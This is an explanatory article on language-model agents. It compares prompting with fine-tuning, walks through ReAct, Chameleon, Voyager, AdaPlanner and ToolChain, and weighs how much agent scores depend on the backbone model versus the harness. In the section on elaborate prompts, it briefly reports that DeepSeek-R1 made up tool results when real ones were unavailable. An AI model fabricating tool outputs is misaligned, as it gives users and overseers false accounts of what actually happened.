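# Prompted and fine-tuned language-model agents: backbone capability, new knowledge and unseen tasks

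## Two ways to make a language model into an agent, and the claim that compares them

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task step by step, with a language model choosing each step. The model might choose to search the web, edit a file or open a cupboard in a simulated house. The program carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next one. The two main ways to build an agent are prompting, which means writing instructions and examples for an existing model, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on records of agents at work.

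Research papers often claim that prompted agents depend on the underlying model, add no new knowledge and generalise poorly to unseen tasks. *Hephaestus*, a paper released in February 2025 by Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues at Amazon and the Georgia Institute of Technology, states this claim concisely. Judging it requires some understanding of which part of an agent prompting and fine-tuning each change.

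### The agent loop

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023) likewise write in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* that language models are, in a rigorous sense, only conditional probability models. To produce a sentence, software repeatedly draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

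The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the billions of numbers inside the function (the "8B" in LLaMA-3-8B stands for eight billion). Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Most of what a model has learned about bathrooms or spelling comes from pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text, and is stored in the weights. The context is all the text the model reads before its next output. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares this limited window to human short-term memory.

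Predicting text is not yet acting. An agent, in the definition that Xi and colleagues use, perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and takes actions. So the builder wraps the model in ordinary code, the harness, which passes the model's output to some environment and feeds the result back. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote this loop down in a form that many later papers share. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ according to a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. With the builder's own text written separately, the policy is

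$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p, c_t), \qquad c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p$ for the prompt (instructions, tool descriptions, worked examples and the task itself) and $c_t$ for the history so far. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from". Yao and colleagues use the word "context" for $c_t$ alone; in the wider sense it covers $p$ as well. An action is itself a string of tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, so its probability is just a product of next-token probabilities:

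$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid p, c_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(w_i \mid p, c_t, w_{<i}).$$

The model can write "thoughts" as well as actions. Thoughts are added to the history but don't change the environment. A trajectory is the full record of thoughts, actions and observations up to the point where the task ends or the agent runs out of turns.

### What prompting and fine-tuning each change

ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household, is a standard test environment for agents. In one of its tasks, the agent is in a room with four cabinets, a countertop, a sink, a toilet and other objects, and must put a spray bottle on the toilet. *ReflAct* (2025) prints a complete trajectory for this task. The agent first writes a thought listing where a spray bottle is likely to be, and decides to check the places one by one. Cabinet 1 holds a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle. Cabinet 2 is closed, so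 the agent opens it and finds a candle and a spray bottle. It takes the spray bottle, goes to the toilet and puts the bottle there, completing the task in six actions.

To make an agent for errands like this one by prompting, a builder pastes the trajectory into $p$ as an exemplar, a worked example for the model to follow, and leaves $\theta$ unchanged. If the new errand is to put a pepper shaker in a drawer, the exemplar shows the model how to phrase commands for the game and how to search sensibly, one place at a time. It doesn't show where pepper shakers tend to be, so that knowledge has to come from the weights. Yao and colleagues likewise call ALFWorld a good fit for language models because finding household objects draws on common sense from pre-training. The exemplar helps only while it is in the prompt, since the weights never change.

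A builder can put more than exemplars in the prompt. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) adds text under headings for strategic guidelines, task workflow, relevant experience and available skills. Its prompts also contain the spray-bottle errand, the same kind of example that *ReAct* used four years earlier, rewritten as tool calls for current models. The command to take the bottle becomes a call to a function named "take", with one field for the object and another for where it comes from.

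Fine-tuning uses such a trajectory differently. In instruction fine-tuning, the text up to some point becomes an input $x$, and what the agent wrote next becomes a target $y$. If $x$ ends with the contents of cabinet 1, then $y$ is "go to cabinet 2". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

which falls as the model gives the recorded text a higher probability. (Jiang and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm, but they call it a negative log-likelihood, which has one.) Over hundreds or thousands of trajectories, the phrasing of commands and the habit of searching in order move into $\theta$. Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, did this for agents that answer questions with a search engine. They prompted GPT-4 to produce trajectories, kept the successful ones and trained smaller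 models on them, and those models could then work with no exemplars in the prompt. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one like this is distillation. It also means that the fine-tuned agents learned from a prompted one.

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs no recorded solution. The model attempts the task itself, and the environment scores each attempt. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, define the goal as the highest expected reward over the agent's own trajectories $\tau$:

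$$\max_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)], \qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid p, c_t)\Big].$$

The sum in the second formula gives the direction to shift the weights to make that attempt's actions more likely, and the reward $R(\tau)$ scales the shift. In ALFWorld the reward is 1 if the bottle ends up on the toilet and 0 otherwise. In this simplest version, a failed attempt therefore leaves the weights unchanged, while a successful one makes all of its actions more likely, including any unnecessary ones. Xi and colleagues sampled eight attempts per task and used GRPO, a refinement that scores each attempt against the others in its group.

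So prompting changes $p$ and both kinds of fine-tuning change $\theta$. The history $c_t$ grows the same way in all cases. Surveys divide the field similarly. Wang and colleagues classify the ways an agent can gain abilities by whether they involve fine-tuning the model. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) separates methods for the training stage from methods for the inference stage, when the model is in use. It calls the backbone, the model that chooses the actions, the agent's reasoning core. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, apply a similar split to models that predict how an environment will respond to an action. A developer can update such a model's parameters on trajectory data or keep the model frozen and shape its input.

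The distinction between prompted and fine-tuned agents is less clear than the notation suggests. "Prompted" describes only what the agent's builder did. The maker of a commercial backbone has usually fine-tuned it extensively before any builder writes a prompt for it, and may well have included agent tasks. A builder can also fine-tune a model and then write an elaborate prompt for it.

### The claim and its support

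In one sentence of their review of related work, Jiang and colleagues criticise the practice of building agents by prompting large language models (LLMs). They write that such agents rely mostly on what the backbone model can already do, gain no new knowledge and have trouble with unseen tasks. They add in brackets that the backbones are "usually commercial LLMs". Chen and colleagues had made part of this criticism in 2023. They observed that most agents of the time prompted off-the-shelf models, that a few exemplars gave those models little to learn from, and that some of the more advanced agents worked only with GPT-4, which made them slow and expensive.

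The sentence in *Hephaestus* ends with two citations, where a reader would look for evidence about unseen tasks. Both cited papers present prompting methods, and Yuchen Zhuang and Chao Zhang co-wrote all three papers.

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaPlanner*, built an agent that writes its plan as Python code and revises the plan when an observation contradicts it. They present the method as widely applicable and criticize a rival with a trained component for being hard to transfer to other tasks, which is nearly the reverse of what the citation suggests. They concede that their agent still needs a few expert demonstrations for complex tasks. In an experiment that comes close to the question, they gave the agent a single demonstration of ALFWorld's simplest task type, "put", and tested it on the other five types. Letting the agent save and reuse its own successful solutions nearly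 doubled its success rate. The initial rate therefore cannot have been much above half, so the agent had some difficulty with the other task types, but it improved without any change to the model's weights.

The other citation gives the claim less support. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ToolChain*, treat the possible sequences of tool calls as a tree and search it for the most efficient path that solves the problem. They call the method a generalisable framework and also apply it to mathematics word problems. They mention unseen tasks only to explain a design choice. The store of past plans may lack the actions that such a task needs, so the program falls back on the stored action with the closest wording. Their results fit the part of the claim about dependence on the backbone model better, since the same method averaged 68.5% on four tool-use tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo and 74.7%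 with GPT-4.

Jiang and colleagues did not test their claim about prompted agents in *Hephaestus*. To compare the underlying abilities of models, they left both prompted and fine-tuned agent frameworks out of their main experiments. A later comparison includes some fine-tuned agent models but no prompted framework. The claim is therefore an assertion in this paper, though it may still be true. Related-work sections often contain claims that have not been checked closely.

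Jiang and colleagues argue that heavy fine-tuning can also hinder generalisation, and can make a model worse at everything other than agent work. They rely on the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that later training mostly teaches it which format to answer in. If that is right, the criticism that prompting adds no new knowledge applies almost as much to fine-tuning. They propose more pre-training instead, on a large body of text about tools and agents, some of which they collected by running the published code of prompted agents. The spray-bottle errand also appears as a sample of this training data.

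### Three claims and a question about ownership

The sentence packs together three claims that could come apart, so each needs its own test.

An agent's dependence on its backbone is how much its success rate changes when we swap the backbone $\theta$ but keep the prompt $p$ and the harness the same. That measurement means little without the opposite experiment, which keeps the backbone and changes everything around it, because an agent could easily depend a lot on both.

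The claim about knowledge is trivially true in the sense that a prompt adds nothing to the weights. But the policy also draws on $p$ and $c_t$. The prompt can include a manual for a tool released last week, and an agent that opens cabinet 2 learns what is inside, which training could not have taught it. The open questions are whether the model can use knowledge it has only read as well as knowledge it was trained on, and whether fine-tuning does add knowledge to the weights.

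The term "unseen" needs the most care. For an agent given the spray-bottle exemplar, an unseen task might be a different object in a different bathroom, a new type of errand such as heating an egg, a shopping website instead of a house, or the same errand with tool calls instead of typed commands. An agent might cope with the first and fail at the last. A task can also be missing from the exemplars but present in the backbone's training data, as the spray bottle's appearance in the *Hephaestus* corpus shows. Jiang and colleagues note that most prominent open models come without detailed information about their data.

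The words in brackets, "usually commercial LLMs", describe a common choice that prompting doesn't require. Zhuang and colleagues also ran their prompting method on LLaMA 2, an open-weight model that others can download and run. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a commercial model from OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues list cost, safety concerns and tool-calling behaviour that may change between versions as drawbacks of closed commercial models. A builder who fine-tunes a commercial model still depends on its owner's prices and decisions, while one who prompts a downloaded model can keep using the same version.

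## How prompted agents work: ReAct, Chameleon and Voyager

A prompted agent's weights stay fixed, so whatever fits it to a task has to be in the prompt, in the harness or already in the model. Systems combine these three in very different ways, which affects how much a builder has to redo for a new task. ReAct, Chameleon and Voyager, which appeared in 2022 and 2023, show this variety well because they have so little in common. AdaPlanner and ToolChain, the two systems that *Hephaestus* cites for its claim about unseen tasks, date from the same period.

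### ReAct: thoughts between actions

Researchers before ReAct had mostly studied written reasoning and action as separate abilities of language models. Yao and colleagues combined them by enlarging the set of things an agent can do. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the environment accepts and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible texts, a ReAct agent chooses from

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}.$$

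The elements of $\mathcal{L}$ are thoughts, which have an effect only through the history, where they influence what the model writes next. Because $\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, an agent would struggle to learn from scratch which thoughts are useful, so Yao and colleagues used a very large pre-trained model, Google's PaLM-540B.

One test Yao and colleagues used was HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require information from two or more Wikipedia passages. They gave the agent three commands: `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the article with that name, or five similar names if no such article exists; `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like Ctrl+F in a browser; and `finish[answer]` ends the attempt. They chose these commands over better search tools to force the model to work out in words what to look for.

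They also wrote the exemplars, picking six HotpotQA questions at random from the training set and writing out the thoughts and actions that would answer each one. For FEVER, where the agent must decide whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, they wrote three. Adding more exemplars did not improve the results.

One of the six exemplars answers a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. An orogeny is an episode of mountain building. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation. The search returns a sentence that doesn't mention an eastern sector. The next thought records this, and `lookup[eastern sector]` shows that the sector extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" shows that the name refers to two different regions, so the next thought is to use the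 American one. `search[High Plains (United States)]` gives a range of about 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and `finish` submits that range as the answer.

A person wrote all of those thoughts and actions. In a real run, the model reads the six exemplars and a new question, then continues the pattern. The harness only runs the loop and stops it after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. The model has to break the question down, choose search terms, detect when a page is unhelpful and decide when it has an answer.

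The agent's success depends heavily on the few exemplars in its prompt. For ALFWorld, the simulated household, Yao and colleagues wrote three trajectories for each of the six task types and built six prompts per type by choosing two of the three in different orders. With the same model and harness, overall success ranged from 48% to 71% depending on the prompts. With the thoughts deleted from the same trajectories, the best result was 45%. The thoughts also guide the agent's actions during a run. In one failed attempt, a person removed a false sentence from one thought and added hints to a later one, and the agent then completed the task.

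These ALFWorld prompts are specific to a task type, so an agent that has to heat an egg sees two examples of heating something. Yao and colleagues say that ReAct generalises strongly "to new task instances". This claim matches what they tested and is narrower than a claim about new types of task.

### Chameleon: a plan made of modules

*Chameleon* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) relies much more on ready-made parts. Its 13 modules include a web search, an image captioner, a tool that reads text in images, a Python interpreter and several prompts to a language model. A planner, which is also a prompted language model, takes a description of each module and a few examples, and outputs a list of module names. The harness then runs the named modules in order.

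Each module $M_t$ receives the current version of the question, $x_{t-1}$, and a cache $k_{t-1}$ of what earlier modules have found. It returns

$$y_t = M_t(x_{t-1};\, k_{t-1}).$$

The harness then updates the question and the cache, using functions that Lu and colleagues wrote by hand for each module. The last module's output is the answer.

For example, one question shows an advertisement and asks which persuasive appeal it mainly uses. The planner's list is `Text_Detector`, `Knowledge_Retrieval`, `Solution_Generator` and `Answer_Generator`. The text detector reads the words in the picture. The knowledge retrieval module prompts a language model for background on persuasive appeals, and the solution generator prompts a language model to reason to an answer. The answer generator, which is rule-based code, picks the option that best matches that answer.

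The people who write the module descriptions do some of the planning. For example, they specify that the text detector is normally for diagrams, charts, tables and maps, and only for questions with an image. Lu and colleagues also set rules for valid plans. On ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions, a plan must end with the solution generator and the answer generator, or the harness discards it and runs only those two modules. These descriptions and rules leave the planner fairly few options. GPT-4 produced only 11 different plans on ScienceQA, with an average length of 3.4 modules.

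Lu and colleagues call their framework "plug-and-play", and a builder can add a module without training anything. Moving to a new benchmark still took a fair amount of writing. For TabMWP, a set of mathematics problems about tables, they wrote a new planner prompt with different rules. That prompt lists nine modules, compared with seven for ScienceQA, and only three appear in both. The shared modules also got new exemplars. The solution generator, for example, has two on ScienceQA and 16 on TabMWP. Lu and colleagues list adapting the system to a wider variety of tasks as an area for improvement.

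Chameleon also writes its whole plan before any module runs, and never revises it. If the text detector misreads the advertisement, the planner can't respond by choosing another tool. Sun and colleagues therefore class Chameleon as an "open-loop" method, one that doesn't adapt to feedback. Chameleon barely counts as an agent if an agent must choose each action based on the previous result.

### Voyager: programs, a library and a critic

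Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and make progressively better tools from wood, stone, iron and diamond. A ReAct agent issues one command at a time, whereas Voyager writes a whole JavaScript program and runs it. GPT-4 proposes tasks, writes the programs and judges whether they worked, using a separate prompt for each job.

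Voyager's "automatic curriculum" proposes tasks. Its prompt states the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible, and asks for a next task that is new but not too hard. It also lists the character's possessions and surroundings, and the tasks completed and failed so far. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) points out, the prompt focuses on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. Voyager cannot see the screen, so the prompt rules out building and planting tasks, whose results would be hard to check. The harness also withholds some information at the start. For example, it adds health and hunger to the prompt only after 15 completed tasks.

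To carry out a task, GPT-4 writes a program using functions that Wang and colleagues supply, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `killMob`. These rely on Mineflayer, an existing software library that handles details like finding a path. The harness runs the program and collects messages from the game about what is missing (an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots, for example) and errors from the code interpreter (no item called "acacia axe" exists, for example).

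GPT-4 then acts as a critic. It compares the task with the character's state to decide whether the program succeeded. If the program failed, GPT-4 suggests what to do. The next prompt includes the failed program, the feedback and the critic's advice. After four failed rounds, the harness moves on to another task.

A program that passes becomes a skill. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of it, and the harness converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts general advice for it. The harness embeds this advice together with the latest feedback, finds the five skills whose descriptions have the closest embeddings, and adds their code to the prompt. New programs can call old ones, so the skills build on each other.

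Wang and colleagues print a skill called `craftWoodenPlanks`, which checks whether the character has a log and calls another function, `mineWoodLog`, if it doesn't. The printed code has a bug. It doesn't recheck the log type after mining, so it requests planks of an undefined type. The critic would miss this bug if the character already had a log when the program first ran, because it checks the result, not the code. The prompt also specifies generic, reusable functions, yet the library includes `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`.

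Wang and colleagues measured how much each part contributes by removing or replacing it while keeping GPT-4. Replacing the curriculum with tasks in a random order cut the number of items the agent discovered by 93%, and removing the critic cut it by 73%. Both parts consist mainly of further prompts to GPT-4, so the gains came from how the builders organised the model's work. The agent still made errors. The curriculum sometimes included obtaining a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game, and GPT-4 tried to use cobblestone as fuel. The critic once failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider.

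### AdaPlanner and ToolChain on generalisation

AdaPlanner also writes programs, but it builds checks into them. In Sun and colleagues' example, the task is to put clean lettuce on a dining table in ALFWorld. The model writes a Python function that divides the task into numbered steps, each ending with an assertion, a line of code that tests whether a condition holds. If the agent reaches the cleaning step but isn't at a sink, the assertion fails. The harness then reports the agent's location, what it is holding and its last three interactions, and the model rewrites the plan and resumes from the step that needs fixing. The program can also call `ask_LLM()`, which has the model pick out a detail from an observation, such as which lettuce the agent found.

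Sun and colleagues warn that a solution the model has revised several times may contain details that were true only in that episode, which could make it a poor guide to other tasks. They therefore keep a solution as an example only if adding it to the prompt raises the success rate. The method also used a good deal of human help in its main tests, with one demonstration for each ALFWorld task type and 38 for the 53 tasks in MiniWoB++, a set of small web-page exercises.

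Zhuang and colleagues search ToolChain's tree of possible plans, in which each node is one tool call, with a version of A*, a classic algorithm for finding cheap paths. At each step the harness picks the unexplored node $n$ with the lowest estimated total cost,

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the path so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the cost still to come. The model then proposes ten possible next calls, and the harness adds the distinct ones to the tree. With the default settings, the cost so far is

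$$g(n) = \sum_i \sqrt{(1-m_i)(1-s_i)},$$

summed over the calls on the path. The score $m_i$ measures how closely the plan up to call $i$ matches a successful plan in memory, and $s_i$ is the share of the ten proposals that contained that call. A call is therefore cheap if it fits past successes and the model proposes it often. The estimate $h(n)$ similarly combines a score from memory with one from the model, which imagines the rest of the plan. A wrong call makes its path more expensive, and the search eventually turns to another branch.

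The memory starts with demonstrations from the benchmark and grows as the agent succeeds. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that scores based on the memory may give inaccurate costs for new actions or tasks. They had no demonstrations for the memory when they applied the method to GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, so they dropped the memory scores and used only those based on the model. On the four tool-use tasks, removing a memory score lowered average success by about 3 points, while removing a score based on the model lowered it by about 7.

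So both papers give some support to a limited version of the claim in *Hephaestus*, that stored solutions and demonstrations may transfer badly. Neither paper presents this as a weakness of prompting in general, and ToolChain without any memory still scored higher than the other prompting methods on GSM8K.

### What a new task requires, and what can go wrong

The five systems differ in how much a builder has to supply for each task.

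| System | What the builder supplies for a task | What carries over unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The commands and a few worked trajectories | The loop of thoughts, actions and observations |
| Chameleon | A planner prompt, a choice of modules, rules for valid plans, exemplars for the modules | The method of running modules in order with a shared cache, and some of the modules |
| Voyager | Minecraft functions and long prompts about Minecraft | Within Minecraft, everything, including the skills; elsewhere, only the overall design |
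| AdaPlanner | A list of actions and demonstrations written as code | The cycle of planning, checking and revising |
| ToolChain | Tool descriptions, demonstrations and a starting memory | The search and the scores that come from the model |

How well a system transfers therefore depends on what counts as a new task. Voyager needs no new text to craft a different tool in Minecraft, but a developer would have to rewrite most of it for a shopping website. ReAct needs much less rewriting because its harness is so small.

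The systems also fail in different ways when the model plans badly. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed ReAct attempts on HotpotQA and attributed 47% to reasoning errors, including loops of repeated thoughts and actions. In another 23%, the search returned nothing useful. Chameleon carries out a bad plan to the end if it follows the rules. AdaPlanner can revise a plan when a check fails, but the model has to write both the check and the revision. ToolChain can abandon a bad step, but only if the model has also proposed a better one.

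A model that can't write code can still run ReAct and could handle much of Chameleon, which needs generated code only for some of the table problems. Voyager and AdaPlanner can't work without code. Code also seems to make planning more reliable for models that can write it. When Sun and colleagues had AdaPlanner plan in ordinary language instead, its success rate fell from 81% to 46% on ALFWorld and from 93% to 66% on MiniWoB++. They think code's stricter form leaves the model less room to make things up.

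In all five systems, the model must follow a set format. ReAct's harness accepts only its own commands, and Chameleon's can't run a module if the planner misspells its name. Voyager's critic must reply in JSON, a strict data format, and is prompted to avoid trailing commas. A harness can catch some of these errors. AdaPlanner, for instance, has the model correct syntax errors before the program runs.

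These designs are now mainly of historical interest. Developers train current models to call tools directly, so a builder usually supplies each tool's name, description and arguments, and the model returns a structured call that the harness can read. Yao and colleagues worried that complex tasks would need more examples than a prompt could hold, but many current models can read hundreds of thousands of tokens. Builders often rely on instructions and tool descriptions, with few examples or none. The basic loop is still much like ReAct's, and coding agents still run a program, read the error and try again, as Voyager did. But models now learn much of what they used to get from examples, such as how to phrase a command and when to stop and think, through the developer's fine-tuning.

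## Backbone capability: how far a prompted agent depends on its model

Let $S(m, h)$ be the score of model $m$ with prompt and harness $h$. Many papers call the prompt and harness together the scaffold. An agent's dependence on its backbone is the change in score when another model $m'$ replaces $m$, which is $S(m', h) - S(m, h)$. The change in score when a different prompt and harness $h'$ replace $h$ is $S(m, h') - S(m, h)$.

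How much an agent's performance changes when its model or harness is swapped depends on which models and harnesses the experimenter chooses. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 was a bigger change than replacing one of today's leading models with another, and rewording an instruction is a smaller change than removing all the tools. So the claim that an agent depends mostly on its model holds only for the models and harnesses compared.

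The word "depend" can also mean different things. There may be a floor of ability below which a model fails whatever the prompt contains. There may be a ceiling on the score a given model can reach with any prompt. Or the prompt may suit one model's habits but not another's, even if the two are equally capable. A builder can fix a poor fit by rewriting the prompt, but getting past a floor or a ceiling takes a better model.

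### Splitting a score difference into parts

Lu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on two benchmarks. They ran each model in two harnesses, Chameleon and chain-of-thought prompting, the second of which has the model write out its reasoning but gives it no tools.

| Benchmark and harness | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Gain from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabMWP, chain of thought | 82.03% | 90.81% | 8.78 |
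| TabMWP, Chameleon | 93.28% | 98.78% | 5.50 |
| ScienceQA, chain of thought | 78.31% | 83.99% | 5.68 |
| ScienceQA, Chameleon | 79.93% | 86.54% | 6.61 |

Take TabMWP, the mathematics problems about tables, and start from ChatGPT with chain of thought. Switching to GPT-4 adds 8.78 points and switching to Chameleon adds 11.25. If the gains simply added up, making both changes would add 20.03 points. It actually adds 16.75, and the shortfall is the interaction:

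$$I = S(m',h') - S(m',h) - S(m,h') + S(m,h) = 98.78 - 90.81 - 93.28 + 82.03 = -3.28.$$

For table problems, splitting the interaction equally between the two changes attributes 7.14 points to the model and 9.61 to the harness. The same split for ScienceQA attributes about 6.1 points to the model and 2.1 to the harness. So with the same system and the same two models, the harness contributes more on table problems, while the model contributes much more on school science. One likely reason is that Chameleon can do its arithmetic in Python. ChatGPT gained 7.46 of the 11.25 points just by writing a program for each table problem, without Chameleon's other tools.

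Whether Chameleon helped the weaker or the stronger model more depends on how the gain is measured. ChatGPT, the weaker model, gained more percentage points, but Chameleon removed 87% of GPT-4's errors on TabMWP and only 63% of ChatGPT's. A model that already scores 91% can't gain 11 points, and claims that elaborate prompts mainly help weak models often overlook this limit.

With more models and harnesses, researchers usually report shares of variance. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, splits the total squared deviation from the overall mean into four parts:

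$$SS_T = SS_M + SS_H + SS_{MH} + SS_R.$$

The variation in scores can be divided into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs of the same model-harness pair. Chameleon's results include no repeated runs, but the other three parts are easy to compute. The model accounts for 35% of the variation on TabMWP and 89% on ScienceQA. These shares are based on squared differences, which exaggerate the larger effect, so they look more lopsided than the differences in points. *MedicalHarness* counts the interaction as part of the harness's share, while other studies list it separately.

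Swapping the model also changed how the agent used the same prompt. ChatGPT's choice of tools followed the exemplars closely, and it called the web search on only 3% of ScienceQA questions, compared with 11% for GPT-4. GPT-4 also consistently generated a search query before searching, as the module descriptions in the prompt advise, while ChatGPT didn't.

### Early swaps: Voyager, ReAct and AgentBench

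Voyager depended heavily on its model. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 for writing programs, but kept GPT-4 for proposing tasks and checking results. The agent discovered 5.7 times as many different items when GPT-4 wrote the programs, so the swap reduced its discoveries by about 82%, comparable to the losses from removing its critic or its curriculum. These losses can't meaningfully be added together, because the parts depend on each other.

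A comparison with AutoGPT, another harness of the time, also suggests that the harness mattered a great deal. Wang and colleagues adapted AutoGPT to Minecraft, with GPT-4 planning the subgoals. It needed 92 rounds of prompting on average to make a first wooden tool, while Voyager needed six. But the comparison favors Voyager, because AutoGPT was not designed for Minecraft.

ReAct moved between models far more easily. Yao and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same prompts they had used with PaLM-540B. On ALFWorld they even used the set of exemplars that had worked best for PaLM, and GPT-3 still did better, completing 78.4% of the 134 tasks to PaLM's 70.9%. They suggest that GPT-3 may have benefited from fine-tuning on human instructions. The notes to their published code, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, give results for all four of their tasks:

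| Task | PaLM-540B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| FEVER | 62.2% | 54% |
| ALFWorld | 70.9% | 78.4% |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 40% | 35.8% |

Each model is ahead on two tasks. A one-point difference on 500 HotpotQA questions is well within chance, and the gap on ALFWorld amounts to ten tasks. PaLM's success rate on ALFWorld had varied by 23 points depending on the exemplars, three times the difference between the two models. The prompts evidently didn't depend on traits specific to PaLM. But comparing two models of similar ability shows little about how badly ReAct would perform with a weak model or how well it could perform with a strong one. Comparing ReAct on GPT-3 and on a much smaller model would have given a very different result.

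A single fixed prompt is a somewhat arbitrary test of how far an agent depends on its model. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ReAct's results on tasks like ALFWorld come mainly from exemplars that closely resemble the task, and that trivial changes such as synonyms can disrupt them. Swapping models under one prompt therefore measures this dependence only for that wording, and the result might differ with another.

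*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early evidence that prompted agents depended on commercial models. It tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux command line, databases, a card game and ALFWorld. Every model got the same simple style of prompt, which asked for a thought and an action each turn. Scores in each environment were rescaled so that the average model scored 1, then averaged across the eight environments. Commercial models averaged 2.15 and open models 0.51. GPT-4 scored 4.01, while the best open model, CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96. On ALFWorld, GPT-4 completed 78% of tasks, GPT-3.5 16% and Llama 2 70B 2%.

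Many of these failures seem to occur because the model falls below the minimum capability an agent needs. On ALFWorld, 64% of attempts ended because the model named an action that didn't exist. In the database tasks, 53% ended because the reply was in the wrong format. But Liu and colleagues note that their database harness checked formats strictly and allowed no second try, and they suspect that some models fell back on similar formats from their training. A more forgiving harness would have let some of those models continue, so the minimum capability depends partly on how the harness is written.

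Size didn't explain the gap, at least among open models. Llama 2 scored 0.77 with 13 billion parameters and 0.78 with 70 billion. Vicuna-13B, which has the same base as the smaller Llama 2 but was trained on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scored 0.93. Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test open models larger than 70 billion parameters, so they never compared GPT-4 with an open model close to its likely size.

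The gap between commercial and open models has narrowed since 2023 but not closed. In January 2026, *AgencyBench* (2026) reported 56.5% for GPT-5.2, the best commercial model it tested, and 38.6% for GLM-4.6, the best open one. The best open model therefore had about two thirds of GPT-5.2's score, whereas in 2023 the best open model had less than a quarter of GPT-4's. This comparison is loose because the tasks and scales differ.

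### Whether elaborate prompts rescue weak models

Adding more to the prompt should help weak models most if they fail because a simple prompt gives them too little guidance, but it shouldn't help them if they lack the minimum capability a prompted agent needs.

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, ran eight models first with ReAct and then with Reflexion, in which the agent critiques a failed attempt in writing and tries again. QwQ-32B-Preview answered no HotpotQA questions correctly with either method, and Reflexion raised its ALFWorld score only from 5% to 7%. GLM-Zero, another weak model, improved from 29% to 58% on ALFWorld. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 95%, so it had little room to improve.

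QwQ seems to fall below the capability floor, yet its accuracy at calling tools with the right parameters rose from 27% to 77% under Reflexion. The floor therefore depends on the kind of task as well as the model. Most of the benchmarks had only 55 tasks each, so a single task changes a score by nearly two percentage points. Reflexion also gives an agent more tries, so some of the gain does not come from the critiques.

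The same experiment gives a reason not to rank backbones on a single scale, because the better choice can depend on the task. It tested three ordinary models and five reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer. Under ReAct, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 94% at generating plans and 16% at calling tools with the right parameters, while GPT-4o scored 20% and 89%. Zhou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to make up a tool's results when real ones weren't available. Reflexion did not change its tool-calling score.

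*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) tested prompting strategies on four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The base prompt contained a game's manual, the history so far and the legal moves. The study then added reflection on past moves, together with either a planner that looks up to three moves ahead or a list of rules that the agent revises between games.

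In a three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the planner raised the smallest model's median score from 0.2 disks to 1 and lowered the largest model's from 2 to 1. On the planning challenges overall, the smallest model gained 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest lost about 0.15. In a simple gambling game that requires little more than counting past rewards, the additions mostly made the small models worse.

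In rock-paper-scissors, the 8-billion-parameter model with reflection and revisable rules reached a median of 26, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter model's 22.2 with the base prompt. But the small model's three runs ranged from 12 to 36, and the large model reached 29 with the same additions. The result is therefore weak evidence that good prompting can replace a better model. Wong and colleagues likewise conclude that size gives the more consistent advantage.

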